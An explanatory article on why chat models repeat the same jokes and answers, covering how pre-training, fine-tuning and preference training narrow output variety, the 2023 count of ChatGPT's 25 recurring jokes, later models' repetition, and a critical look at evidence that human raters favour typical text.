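# Why chat models repeat the same jokes and answers: how training on human preferences narrows what they say

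## How a chat model is trained and how it draws a reply

Mode collapse occurs when a language model concentrates its output on one or a few answers even though many good ones exist. In a familiar example, a user asks a chat model such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for a joke, refreshes to get another, and gets the same one, perhaps with a word or two changed. The same thing happens with other open-ended requests. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked a chat model for the names of US states, it kept giving California and Texas. The term "mode" comes from statistics, where it means the most common value in a set, and here it refers to the most probable answer in a model's distribution.

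In most accounts, the repetition comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, especially the part that relies on human preferences. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the raters, who they think have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts. Earlier researchers they cite attribute it instead to the optimization method, or to the example answers that the model imitates before any rater is involved.

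When a user types "tell me a joke", software draws the reply from a chat model's probabilities instead of retrieving a stored one. Explaining why a joke repeats therefore requires knowing how those probabilities are distributed and which stage of training made them that way.

### Pre-training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole reply gives the probability of that reply:

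P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

So a model that predicts only one token at a time still defines a distribution over every joke that anyone could write.

Pre-training, the first and longest phase, sets these probabilities from a very large collection of writing. An explainer on AI misbehaviour from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example "to be or not to …". If the model confidently predicts "the", its loss (the number that measures its error) is high, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make "be" more probable. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

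Pre-training with this loss rewards a model for matching the spread of what people write, including rare continuations. Suppose that in the training text, "my favourite colour is" leads to "blue" 40% of the time and to "green" 10% of the time. The model gets its lowest average loss by giving "blue" a probability of 40% and "green" 10%. Putting all the probability on "blue" would make the average loss infinite, because the loss grows without limit as the probability given to a token that does occur approaches zero.

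Olmo 3 is a convenient example of the scale of this training because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data and intermediate models from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, then a shorter stage on long documents. For the larger of the two model sizes, these three stages took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about 9. The second stage deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base model, as the model is called at this point, does not reflect only ordinary human writing.

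A base model continues the text it is given, even when that text is a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the calendar. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

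Given a request for a joke, a base model could produce a joke, three more requests for jokes, or a forum thread in which somebody complains that the joke is old. Its output is varied, but users don't want some of that variety. Part of the fall in variety after pre-training comes from removing continuations that don't answer the request.

### Post-training

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Lambert sorts its methods into three kinds: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The classic recipe uses the first two and comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data.

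In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for InstructGPT; the resulting set had about 13,000 training prompts. The model still learns to predict the next token with the same loss, but on different text. Each example has a fixed format, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and only the assistant's part counts towards the loss. After this stage, the model answers the question about France with "The capital of France is Paris" and stops.

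SFT still trains the model to match a spread, but now it is the spread of the example answers. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) argue in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that on a fairly small dataset, cross-entropy pushes the model towards the few answers in the dataset and away from other plausible ones. Today's datasets are larger than InstructGPT's, often around a million examples, but other language models write much of the material, and examples from a handful of models may be less varied than their number suggests.

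The second kind of post-training uses comparisons, because people find it easier to pick which of two answers they prefer than to write a good one. Labelers for InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is reasonable for a matter of taste.

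OpenAI then trained a reward model on the pairs. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. To get from scores to choices that people sometimes make one way and sometimes the other, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

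Suppose one joke scores 2 and another scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters choose the first joke 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as well as possible.

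Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the scores to train the chat model. The chat model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the chat model's probabilities so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human takes part in this step. InstructGPT used about 31,000 unlabeled prompts for it.

Without a constraint, this process would push the model toward whatever answers the reward model overrates. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training compares the probability that the model now gives an answer with the probability that a reference model gave it, normally the model as it stood after SFT. The more the new probability exceeds the old one, the more the penalty reduces the answer's reward.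 A weight, β, sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and leaves it less room to raise its score.

Ouyang and colleagues used the penalty to stop the model from over-exploiting the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it also preserves variety and prevents a collapse onto single high-reward answers. But the penalty works by pulling the model back towards the reference model, so it cannot add variety that the reference model lacks. The optimum also still favours high-scoring answers, because it multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the score.

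Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model. It uses the preference pairs to directly raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, again with the reference model as the baseline. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. DPO is much simpler to run, and many developers of open models adopted it from late 2023 on. Preference pairs can also be judged by a model instead of a person. A GPT model judged some of the pairs used to train Olmo 3's chat version.

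Recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, so no rater or reward model is needed. For example, the program may compare the answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem or run the code the model wrote. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct both went through SFT, DPO and then this kind of reinforcement learning. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. A third version, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies the reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

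The order and number of training stages vary by developer, and by 2026 several developers had moved to a more branched process. Lambert describes recipes in which the developer trains a set of specialist models after a shared SFT stage and then distils them into one final model. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten. Users of a commercial chat model usually cannot tell which stages it went through or which stage led it to repeat a particular joke.

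### Two different goals

Pre-training and preference training have different goals. Rafailov and colleagues give a good example of why preference training is useful. If half of people believe a misconception, a model that matches human writing should repeat it about half the time, which nobody wants from an assistant. For factual questions, the purpose of preference training is to narrow the distribution of answers.

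A request for a joke has no single correct answer, but the model is trained on it in the same way as on any other prompt. In standard RLHF, the reward model scores one answer to one prompt and the episode ends. The score doesn't depend on which joke the model told last time, so the model gets no reward for variety. Suppose nine jokes score 1.0 and a tenth scores 1.1. Picking evenly among the ten gives an average score of 1.01, while always picking the tenth gives 1.1. Apart from the KL penalty, nothing in the objective discourages the model from telling the tenth joke every time.

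Lambert explains the contrast by where the examples come from. In SFT they come from a dataset, and the model has a large loss wherever it gives almost no probability to an answer in that dataset. This favours covering all the peaks of the distribution, or "mode covering". In reinforcement learning the model generates the examples itself. It is not penalised for never producing a particular answer, however good, so it can settle on one peak and miss the others, which is "mode seeking".

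This argument is a reason to suspect that preference training reduces variety, but it doesn't establish that SFT keeps variety and reinforcement learning destroys it. The same reasoning suggests that reinforcement learning should make a model forget more of its old skills than SFT does. Lambert reports that it forgets less, because training on the model's own answers keeps each change close to what the model could already do. Whether preference training reduces variety in a given model therefore has to be measured.

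### Drawing a reply

Once training ends, the probabilities stay fixed. To produce a reply, software feeds the prompt to the model and gets a probability for every possible next token. It picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure until it picks a token that marks the end.

A few tokens near the start of a joke determine which joke the model tells, and most of its other picks hardly matter. After "Why did the", the next token could be "chicken", "tomato" or a hundred other things, but after "Why did the chicken cross the", almost all of the rest is settled. If the model puts nearly all its probability on one option at those early tokens, it will usually tell the same joke.

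Refreshing a reply makes a new draw from the same distribution. The software discards the old reply and starts again from the same prompt. If the user instead types "tell me another" in the same conversation, the first joke becomes part of the text the model continues from, which changes the probabilities.

If a model knows exactly ten jokes and is equally likely to tell any of them each time, its second joke will match its first 10% of the time. A user who asks for five jokes will get five different ones only about 30% of the time (1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6), so a single repeat is weak evidence that a model has favourites.

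Now suppose one joke has a 90% chance and the other nine share the remaining 10%. Two draws both give the top joke with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and matches among the other nine add only about a tenth of a percentage point. Five draws all give the top joke 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. The model can still produce all ten jokes, and someone could collect them by asking enough times, but most users would conclude that it has only one.

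The temperature setting changes these odds when a token is drawn, without changing the model. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. A lower temperature makes likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones rarer, while a higher one makes the probabilities more even.

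Suppose a single token determines which of the ten jokes the model tells. At a temperature of 0.6, the top joke's share rises from 90% to over 99%. At a temperature of 2, it falls to 50%. But the temperature applies to every token in the reply, so raising it enough to give the rarer jokes a fair chance also gives one to tokens that make no sense in the middle of a sentence.

At the other extreme, the software always takes the most likely token. Small numerical differences aside, every refresh then returns the same text, however the model was trained. CSET notes that this tends to make longer replies repetitive. Many systems also cut off the least likely tokens before drawing one. With "top-p" at 0.95, for example, the software keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A fair comparison of two models needs the same settings for both.

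### Measuring variety

Counting exact repeats works badly for real replies, because a model can tell the same joke in many wordings, so researchers usually compare meanings. They run each reply through a separate model that turns it into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings is close to 0 for two versions of the same joke and larger for two unrelated jokes.

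The simplest measure of output diversity is the average of this distance over all pairs of replies. An average near 0 means that the replies are nearly the same. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 replies to each prompt, which makes 120 pairs, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. If different jokes in the example above have a distance of exactly 1, the average distance equals the chance that two draws differ, which is 0.90 for the even model and 0.19 for the lopsided one.

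An average distance is hard to picture, and Friedman and Dieng proposed a more readable number in *The Vendi Score* (2022). It estimates how many really different items a sample contains. The calculation starts from a table of the similarity between every reply and every other, scaled so that its diagonal sums to one. From this table one computes the eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which also sum to one and behave roughly like the shares of the separate groups in the sample. The score, which *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) classes among the measures of an "effective number", is the exponential of their entropy:

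Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score runs from 1, when all n replies are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. When replies are either identical or wholly unlike, the eigenvalues equal the shares of the distinct replies. In a large sample, the model with ten equally likely jokes therefore scores 10, and the model with the 90% favourite scores about 1.7. Together, the nine rare jokes add less than one to the score, which roughly matches the experience of a user who keeps regenerating the reply.

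Real models score in a similar range. Across 15 kinds of task, Karouzos and colleagues found a score of about 3.4 for the Olmo 3 base model and about 1.8 for the finished ones. The tasks include school mathematics, where all 16 replies should agree, so the averages don't measure lost jokes. The temperature of 0.6 is also below the 1.0 recommended for the base model, which probably makes the base model look less varied than it is in normal use. Both measures depend on the embeddings, so two different puns about coffee count as nearly the same joke if the embedding model places them close together.

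## The 25 jokes of ChatGPT, and what later models do

The first systematic count of a chat model's jokes appears to date from January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times. While trying it out, they had noticed that it often repeated a joke exactly and that the jokes were oddly polished. They suspected that it was repeating jokes from its training data, or even from a hard-coded list.

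ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had fine-tuned with RLHF. Jentzsch and Kersting asked it for jokes using ten differently worded requests, such as "I would love to hear a joke." They sent each request in a new conversation so that earlier jokes couldn't influence later ones. ChatGPT had no official API yet, so they entered the prompts through the public website, at no more than 74 an hour, between 22 and 31 January. Almost every reply contained one joke, but "do you know any good jokes?" sometimes produced several, which brought the total to 1,008.

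They then removed exact duplicates, which left 348 replies. Next they removed stray line breaks and opening lines such as "How about this one", which left 128. Finally, they merged different wordings of the same pun, such as two versions of a joke about a bicycle. This gave a list of 25 frequent jokes that covered over 90% of all the replies. The paper gives the number covered as both 917 and 909, and the counts in its list add up to 920, but each is 90% or 91% of the total.

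| Joke | Times told | Share of 1,008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did the scarecrow win an award? Because he was outstanding in his field. | 140 | 13.9% |
| Why did the tomato turn red? Because it saw the salad dressing. | 122 | 12.1% |
| Why was the math book sad? Because it had too many problems. | 121 | 12.0% |
| Why don't scientists trust atoms? Because they make up everything. | 119 | 11.8% |
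| Why did the cookie go to the doctor? Because it was feeling crumbly. | 79 | 7.8% |
| Why couldn't the bicycle stand up by itself? Because it was two-tired. | 52 | 5.2% |

The top four jokes account for 502 of the 1,008, or just under half. The counts then fall quickly, and the last two jokes on the list came up five times each.

The list of 25 jokes leaves out about 90 of ChatGPT's 1,008 replies. Roughly half of these were variations on the 25, such as a sad physics book in place of the math book, and some of the rest may have been new. Later writers sometimes mistake 25 for the total number of different jokes ChatGPT told. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), for example, cites "fewer than 25 distinct jokes". The jokes were even more alike in form than in content, since all but one of the 1,008 were a question followed by an answer.

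Based on these counts, the chance that two fresh requests return the same joke is about 8%, calculated by squaring each joke's share and adding the results. A model with 13 equally likely jokes would repeat itself at the same rate. Someone who asked for a joke in each of five new chats would have seen at least one repeat about 55% of the time. ChatGPT in early 2023 favoured a small set of jokes, but it was far less repetitive than a model that tells one joke nine times out of ten.

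Rewording the request made no noticeable difference to the jokes, but changing its subject did. In tests outside their main count, Jentzsch and Kersting asked for jokes about cats, physics students or machine learning, and ChatGPT fitted the new subject into the old question-and-answer pattern. In one joke, a physics student broke up with a lab partner because there was no chemistry. In another, a cat put its paw in the air because it wanted to catch a snowflake, which follows the format of a joke but has no pun. Repeating the request about machine learning gave different jokes each time. So ChatGPT could produce other jokes, though often worse ones, but it rarely did when the request named no subject.

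### Neither a fixed list nor new jokes

Jentzsch and Kersting concluded that nobody had hard-coded the jokes. If software were picking at random from a list of 25, each joke would have come up about 37 times, but the counts ranged from 5 to 140. Uneven counts don't rule out a list, though, because a programmer could give some entries more weight than others. The altered jokes are better evidence. In one of the 25, a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash. In another joke, a man puts his watch in a blender to make time fly. Twice, ChatGPT told a version in which the man puts his money in the blender to make time fly, which makes no sense. Nobody would write that into a list, but a model that builds a joke token by token can easily switch from one joke to another partway through.

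They also concluded that most of the jokes were old. An ordinary web search finds all 25, in the exact wording ChatGPT used. They point out that people mostly retell jokes too.

They guessed that ChatGPT had memorized the jokes it repeated during training, perhaps in the RLHF stage, but they couldn't check without access to the model, its training data or the examples that OpenAI used for RLHF. Sending more prompts wouldn't have helped, because several causes could produce the same replies. The base model might already have produced the scarecrow joke often. The contractors who wrote example answers for SFT might have used it, or raters might have preferred it to other jokes. OpenAI might also have run the website at a low temperature. To tell these causes apart, they would have had to repeat the count on each earlier stage of the model, at the same sampling settings, but OpenAI kept those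 stages private.

### The symptom in later models

For the forum post *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, StefanHex (2025) sent "Tell me a funny joke" to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three replied with the atoms joke, fourth on the 2023 list, in nearly the same words. When StefanHex asked each model for five more jokes, the only joke that appeared in two of the sets was the one about skeletons that don't have the guts to fight, which is also on the 2023 list.

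Three replies are a very small sample, but they are still some evidence. If each model had drawn its joke from ChatGPT's 2023 distribution, all three would have told the same one less than 1% of the time. However, posts like this one overstate how often models agree, because people who get three different jokes have little reason to write about it. StefanHex also tried other questions and found less agreement on some, such as a request for a dish to cook.

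StefanHex also asked the three models for their "#1 fact about the ocean", and all three replied that it produces about half of the world's oxygen, or more. Claude listed eight candidate facts in its reasoning before answering, and Gemini listed five, but both picked oxygen. So at least in this case, the models didn't give the same answer because they lacked alternatives.

TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated and human-reviewed, describes a similar test that the podcast presenter Mikah Sargent ran on GPT-6 in October 2026. In five temporary chats, he asked for a short text to a friend, Sam, cancelling dinner that night. Personalization was off, so his saved memories and instructions did not affect the replies. All five texts cancelled dinner and included an apology. Three contained the words "I need to cancel dinner tonight", and the other two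 were identical to each other.

Models with very different amounts of variety could produce one identical pair among five replies. A model with ten equally likely texts would usually produce a repeat, and a model with fifty would still do so in about 19% of such tests. The task also leaves little room for variety, because Sargent gave no reason for cancelling and no new date. A person writing five such texts might well repeat a phrase. TWiT points out that five chats can't show why the replies were alike.

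No one seems to have published a count like the 2023 one for 2026 models. Humour research often measures something other than repetition. *HumorRank* (2026), for example, ranks models by having a judge compare their jokes in pairs and pick the funnier one.

The nearest substitute is *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), which collected 64 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts from NoveltyBench, a test of variety. One of the prompts is "Tell me a dad joke." A classifier grouped the replies that gave essentially the same answer. On average, the 64 replies contained only 2.8 different answers for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 5.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 6.0 for its smaller GPT-5-nano, and 18.1 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

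For comparison, 64 draws from ChatGPT's 2023 distribution would contain about 17 of the 25 listed jokes, plus a few others. The 2026 averages measure something different, so the gap doesn't establish that the Claude models are much more repetitive than the old ChatGPT. The averages cover every kind of prompt, including five-sentence stories and requests to name a UFC fighter, and a classifier may group answers more or less strictly than two people sorting puns. They do show that commercial models still repeated themselves on open-ended requests in 2026, and that some did so much more than others.

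### Why these jokes?

The simplest explanation is that the jokes are common on the web. All 25 are easy to find there, and a model gives a high probability to a joke that appears thousands of times in its pre-training text. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) argue that new jokes are at a disadvantage because next-token prediction conflicts with the surprise that comedy needs. A well-known joke avoids this conflict because its punchline may surprise a listener even though a model that has seen it many times can easily predict it.

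Memorization explains which jokes come up better than it explains why there are so few. The web contains a great many jokes, and pre-training teaches a model to match their spread. StefanHex similarly objects that the answers are far more uniform than web text would suggest. A researcher could test the explanation by counting how often each joke appears in a model's pre-training data and comparing those counts with how often the base model tells it. If memorization is enough to explain the repetition, the base model should already repeat the same few jokes about as often as the chat model does.

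A reply to StefanHex's post suggests that later models learned the atoms joke from earlier chatbots. People publish their conversations with ChatGPT, these end up in the next model's training data, and that model learns to answer joke requests the same way. Another reply suggests a more direct route, in which developers train their models on other models' output and share the resulting datasets. Either route could explain why different companies' models tell the same joke, a similarity that larger studies have since examined across many kinds of prompt. Neither easily explains the 2023 count, because ChatGPT had been public for only two months and is unlikely to have learned its most frequent jokes from its own published chats. A developer could test the idea by training two otherwise identical models, one of them on data without chatbot transcripts, and checking whether that one tells the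 atoms joke less often.

The raters may also be responsible. One reply to StefanHex suggests that each company's raters reward the jokes that the most people will find acceptable. If only a few jokes meet that standard, separate companies could arrive at the same ones without copying each other. If this explanation is right, a reward model should score a familiar joke above an unfamiliar one that people find equally funny, and repetition should rise during preference training. Raters' preferences can't be the only cause, because models can repeat jokes after SFT alone.

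The last explanation, which applies mainly to jokes and verse, starts with tokenization. A language model receives each token as a number, and nothing in the numbers for "two" and "too" indicates that the words sound alike. The model can learn this only indirectly, from rhymes, misspellings and people explaining puns. It may therefore mistake a new pun that depends on sound for nonsense. The reward model is also a language model, so it has the same weakness. During RLHF, the safest policy would then be to tell the few jokes that the model has reliably learned to recognize as jokes.

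Some of the 2023 results fit this account. Jentzsch and Kersting also asked ChatGPT to explain its 25 jokes. It missed the play on "side" in the joke about the chicken that crossed the playground "to get to the other slide", and brought in baseball slides. It invented a pun on "categorized" to explain its own meaningless joke about a cookie that went to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized". The four most frequent jokes also depend on double meanings, such as those of "make up" and "problems", and hardly on sound.

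But ChatGPT correctly explained "two-tired" and the banana that "wasn't peeling well", which both depend on sound. It may have learned those explanations along with the jokes, so its answers don't show whether tokenization makes puns based on sound harder for it. A fairer test would use newly written puns, half based on sound and half on double meanings. If a model failed mostly on the puns based on sound, tokenization would be a plausible reason for it to avoid new puns. It still couldn't explain why models repeat the same facts about the ocean or the same texts to Sam.

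The most informative experiment would repeat the 2023 count at every training stage of a single model with public training data, using the same prompts and temperature. If the scarecrow joke already dominated the base model's jokes, the web would be the likely source. If its share jumped after SFT, that would point to the example answers, including any written by other chatbots. A jump after preference training could come from either rater preferences or tokenization, so to separate the two, researchers would also need to check whether raters favour familiar answers even when those answers don't depend on how words sound.

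## Do human raters prefer the more typical answer? The HelpSteer test

Zhang and colleagues argue that raters show typicality bias whatever the subject, meaning that they prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts. Their paper came out in October 2025 and later appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

In a web post about the paper, Zhang, Yu and colleagues put part of the blame for mode collapse on "us humans". If they are right, even a perfect reward model wouldn't solve the problem, because it would reproduce the raters' bias along with their good judgement. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't solve it either, because a preference that most raters share doesn't cancel out in a large dataset the way random errors do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also argues that more comparisons wouldn't help.

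### The psychology behind it

The hypothesis rests on four ideas from psychology. One is the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after meeting them repeatedly, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968. Another is processing fluency, or how easily someone takes in a text. People tend to judge text that is easy to take in as truer and better, and Zhang and colleagues cite Rolf Reber and colleagues (2004) and Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer (2009) for this.

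The availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in a 1973 paper, is people's tendency to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Schema congruity theory predicts that people examine information less critically when it fits what they already expect. Zhang and colleagues take this theory from George Mandler and from a 1989 paper by Joan Meyers-Levy and Alice Tybout.

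These ideas make a typicality bias plausible, but they describe people in general, and raters are usually paid workers who follow written guidelines. The ideas also fit some kinds of text better than others. Fluency probably helps an explanation of how vaccines work, but a joke needs some surprise, and a rater who has heard the scarecrow joke many times may like it less.

### The reward equation

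To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues write the score that raters' preferences imply as a sum:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r_true is how well the answer does the task, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model gives to that answer, and ε is noise. The weight of typicality is α, which is positive if raters give typical answers extra credit and zero if they don't care how typical an answer is.

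Nobody can count how often a rater has seen a phrase, so the base model's probability serves as a substitute. A base model assigns higher probability to wording that resembles what people often write, and raters' preferences have not yet influenced it. The logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, which is easier to work with.

The noise term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for two answers to one prompt and drops out when a rater compares them. If the answers are also equally good, r_true drops out as well, and the Bradley-Terry model gives

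P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (log π_ref(A | x) − log π_ref(B | x))))

Estimating α therefore requires pairs of equally good answers to the same prompt, a base model's likelihood for each answer, and a record of which answer raters preferred.

### The test on HelpSteer

Zhang and colleagues took the raters' opinions from a public dataset by the chip maker NVIDIA, which *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes. It has about 10,500 prompts. The data vendor Scale AI wrote about half, and templates produced the rest. An NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters wrote four answers to each prompt. About 200 raters in the United States then scored the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After quality checks, 37,120 rated answers remained.

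HelpSteer suits the test because it rates correctness and helpfulness separately. Zhang and colleagues treat correctness as the true quality of an answer and helpfulness as the score that includes any bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from the training set, each pair with the same prompt and the same correctness rating. They computed the likelihood of every answer under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base. Then they fitted the Bradley-Terry formula, using the difference in likelihood to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating.

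They also ran a version with all 28,283 pairs, in which the difference in correctness served as a second predictor.

| Pairs | Base model | α | Standard error | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6,874 with equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B Base | 0.57 | 0.07 | 1.42 |
| 6,874 with equal correctness | GLM 4.5 Base | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.47 |
| 28,283, adjusted for correctness | Llama 3.1 405B Base | 0.46 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
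| 28,283, adjusted for correctness | GLM 4.5 Base | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.83 |

All four estimates are positive and many standard errors from zero, so chance is very unlikely to explain them. The standard errors account for pairs that share a prompt.

With α = 0.57, an answer whose log-likelihood is one unit higher has about a 64% chance of getting the better rating (1/(1 + exp(−0.57))). With the GLM estimate, the chance is about 66%. But one unit is a large gap in this dataset, because the odds ratios imply that the standard deviation of the gap among the matched pairs was about 0.6. With a gap of that size, the more typical answer gets the better rating about 59% of the time.

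These percentages apply only to pairs in which one answer was rated more helpful than the other. Four answers to a prompt make six pairs, so 37,120 answers should make roughly 55,000 pairs, about twice as many as the larger analysis used. Most of the missing pairs were probably ties in helpfulness, which the formula cannot use. If so, raters saw no difference in helpfulness between many of the answers, regardless of how typical they were.

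### Likelihood of an answer or of a token?

The equation uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues state in the appendix that they used the average per token for the fit. The whole-answer value is that average multiplied by the number of tokens, so the choice changes what 0.57 means.

If the base model considers one 100-token answer 2.7 times as probable as another, their total log-likelihoods differ by 1. Putting α = 0.57 into the equation as written gives the more probable answer a 64% chance of winning. But the fitted formula uses the difference per token, which is only 0.01, and gives a chance of about 50.1%. For the fitted formula to give 64%, each token would have to be 2.7 times as probable on average, a total log-likelihood difference of 100.

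If all answers had the same length, one could convert between the two versions by dividing α by the number of tokens. HelpSteer answers average about 500 characters, or somewhat over 100 tokens, so the equivalent weight on a whole answer would be about 0.005. Any calculation that uses the probabilities of whole answers to work out what the bias does to a trained model should start from roughly 0.005 rather than 0.57.

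Real answers differ in length, so average and total log-likelihood can rank them differently. A 50-token answer with an average log-likelihood of −1.5 has a total of −75, while a 150-token answer with an average of −1.2 has a total of −180. The longer answer is more typical per token but far less probable as a whole. HelpSteer raters gave wordier answers slightly higher helpfulness scores, and longer answers nearly always have lower total likelihoods, so refitting with totals could give an α well below 0.005, or even a negative one. The test supports the claim that raters prefer text that is predictable from word to word, which is weaker than the equation's claim.

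### What else the raters may have liked

The test holds only correctness fixed, and raters had other reasons to find an answer helpful. The most worrying is coherence, which Wang and colleagues define as consistency and clarity of expression. In their data, its correlation with helpfulness is 0.63, compared with 0.85 for correctness. They later measured the coherence of a model's answers automatically, using perplexity under a base model. Perplexity is another form of per-token likelihood, and it falls as the likelihood rises. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured typicality with nearly the same number that Wang and colleagues used to measure coherence.

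Following instructions is another possible reason. If a user asks for three bullet points, raters may give a long paragraph with the right facts the same correctness score as a bulleted answer, but a lower helpfulness score. A base model would probably also assign the paragraph a lower probability, since the prompt makes a list more predictable. Many HelpSteer prompts are also requests for a summary, a rewrite or facts from a supplied passage, and an answer that stays close to the passage is both more likely and often more useful.

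Length could also contribute to α. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) first scored short stories by average surprise per token, and very short texts scored as unusual just because they were short. A model predicts the first tokens of a text poorly, and a short text has few later tokens to bring the average down. Showing the model the prompt first largely fixed this, and the likelihood in the reward equation is also conditioned on the prompt. But the HelpSteer fit has no term for length, so α could still include some of the raters' preference for longer answers.

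Zhang and colleagues could check much of this with their existing data by adding the ratings for coherence, complexity and verbosity to the fit. But if people see familiar text as clearer than it is, the coherence ratings already include part of the bias, and adjusting for them would remove some of the effect the test is meant to find. If α stayed clearly positive anyway, the case for a typicality bias would be much stronger.

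Even correctness is only roughly equal within a pair, because two answers that both score 3 out of 4 can differ in quality and raters make mistakes. In the initial round of NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement on correctness was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.72 after the team clarified the guidelines. If likelier answers are also more often correct, differences in correctness that the ratings missed would look like a preference for typical text. The odds ratios give some reason to suspect this, because they imply that gaps in likelihood were about twice as large in the full set as among pairs with equal correctness.

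But errors in the correctness ratings could also hide some of the bias. If fluent text seems truer, raters will have rated some typical answers as more correct than they are. The test would then pair such an answer with one that is actually more accurate, and the typical answer's advantage in helpfulness would understate the raters' preference for typical text.

Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment shows how hard it is to separate predictability from quality. They wanted pairs of short stories by the same model that were equally good but differed in predictability. They made some of the less predictable stories by raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, and found others among the model's ordinary output. They then read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic,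 such as a clock that is a neon display in one sentence and a metal ball in the next. Eight pairs are few, and four had been picked for an unusually wide gap in predictability. Even so, someone who knew only the stories' likelihoods and the two readers' choices would see a typicality bias, even though the readers had good reasons for at least some of those choices.

### Ratings are not comparisons

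HelpSteer raters scored each answer independently. Wang and colleagues chose this method because the work grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the number of possible comparisons grows much faster. The pairs in the test therefore come from separate scores, and no rater had to choose between two answers. For ordinary preference data, raters compare answers side by side. This could strengthen the bias, if raters choose the more familiar of two equally good answers, or weaken it, if a fresh answer stands out next to a dull one.

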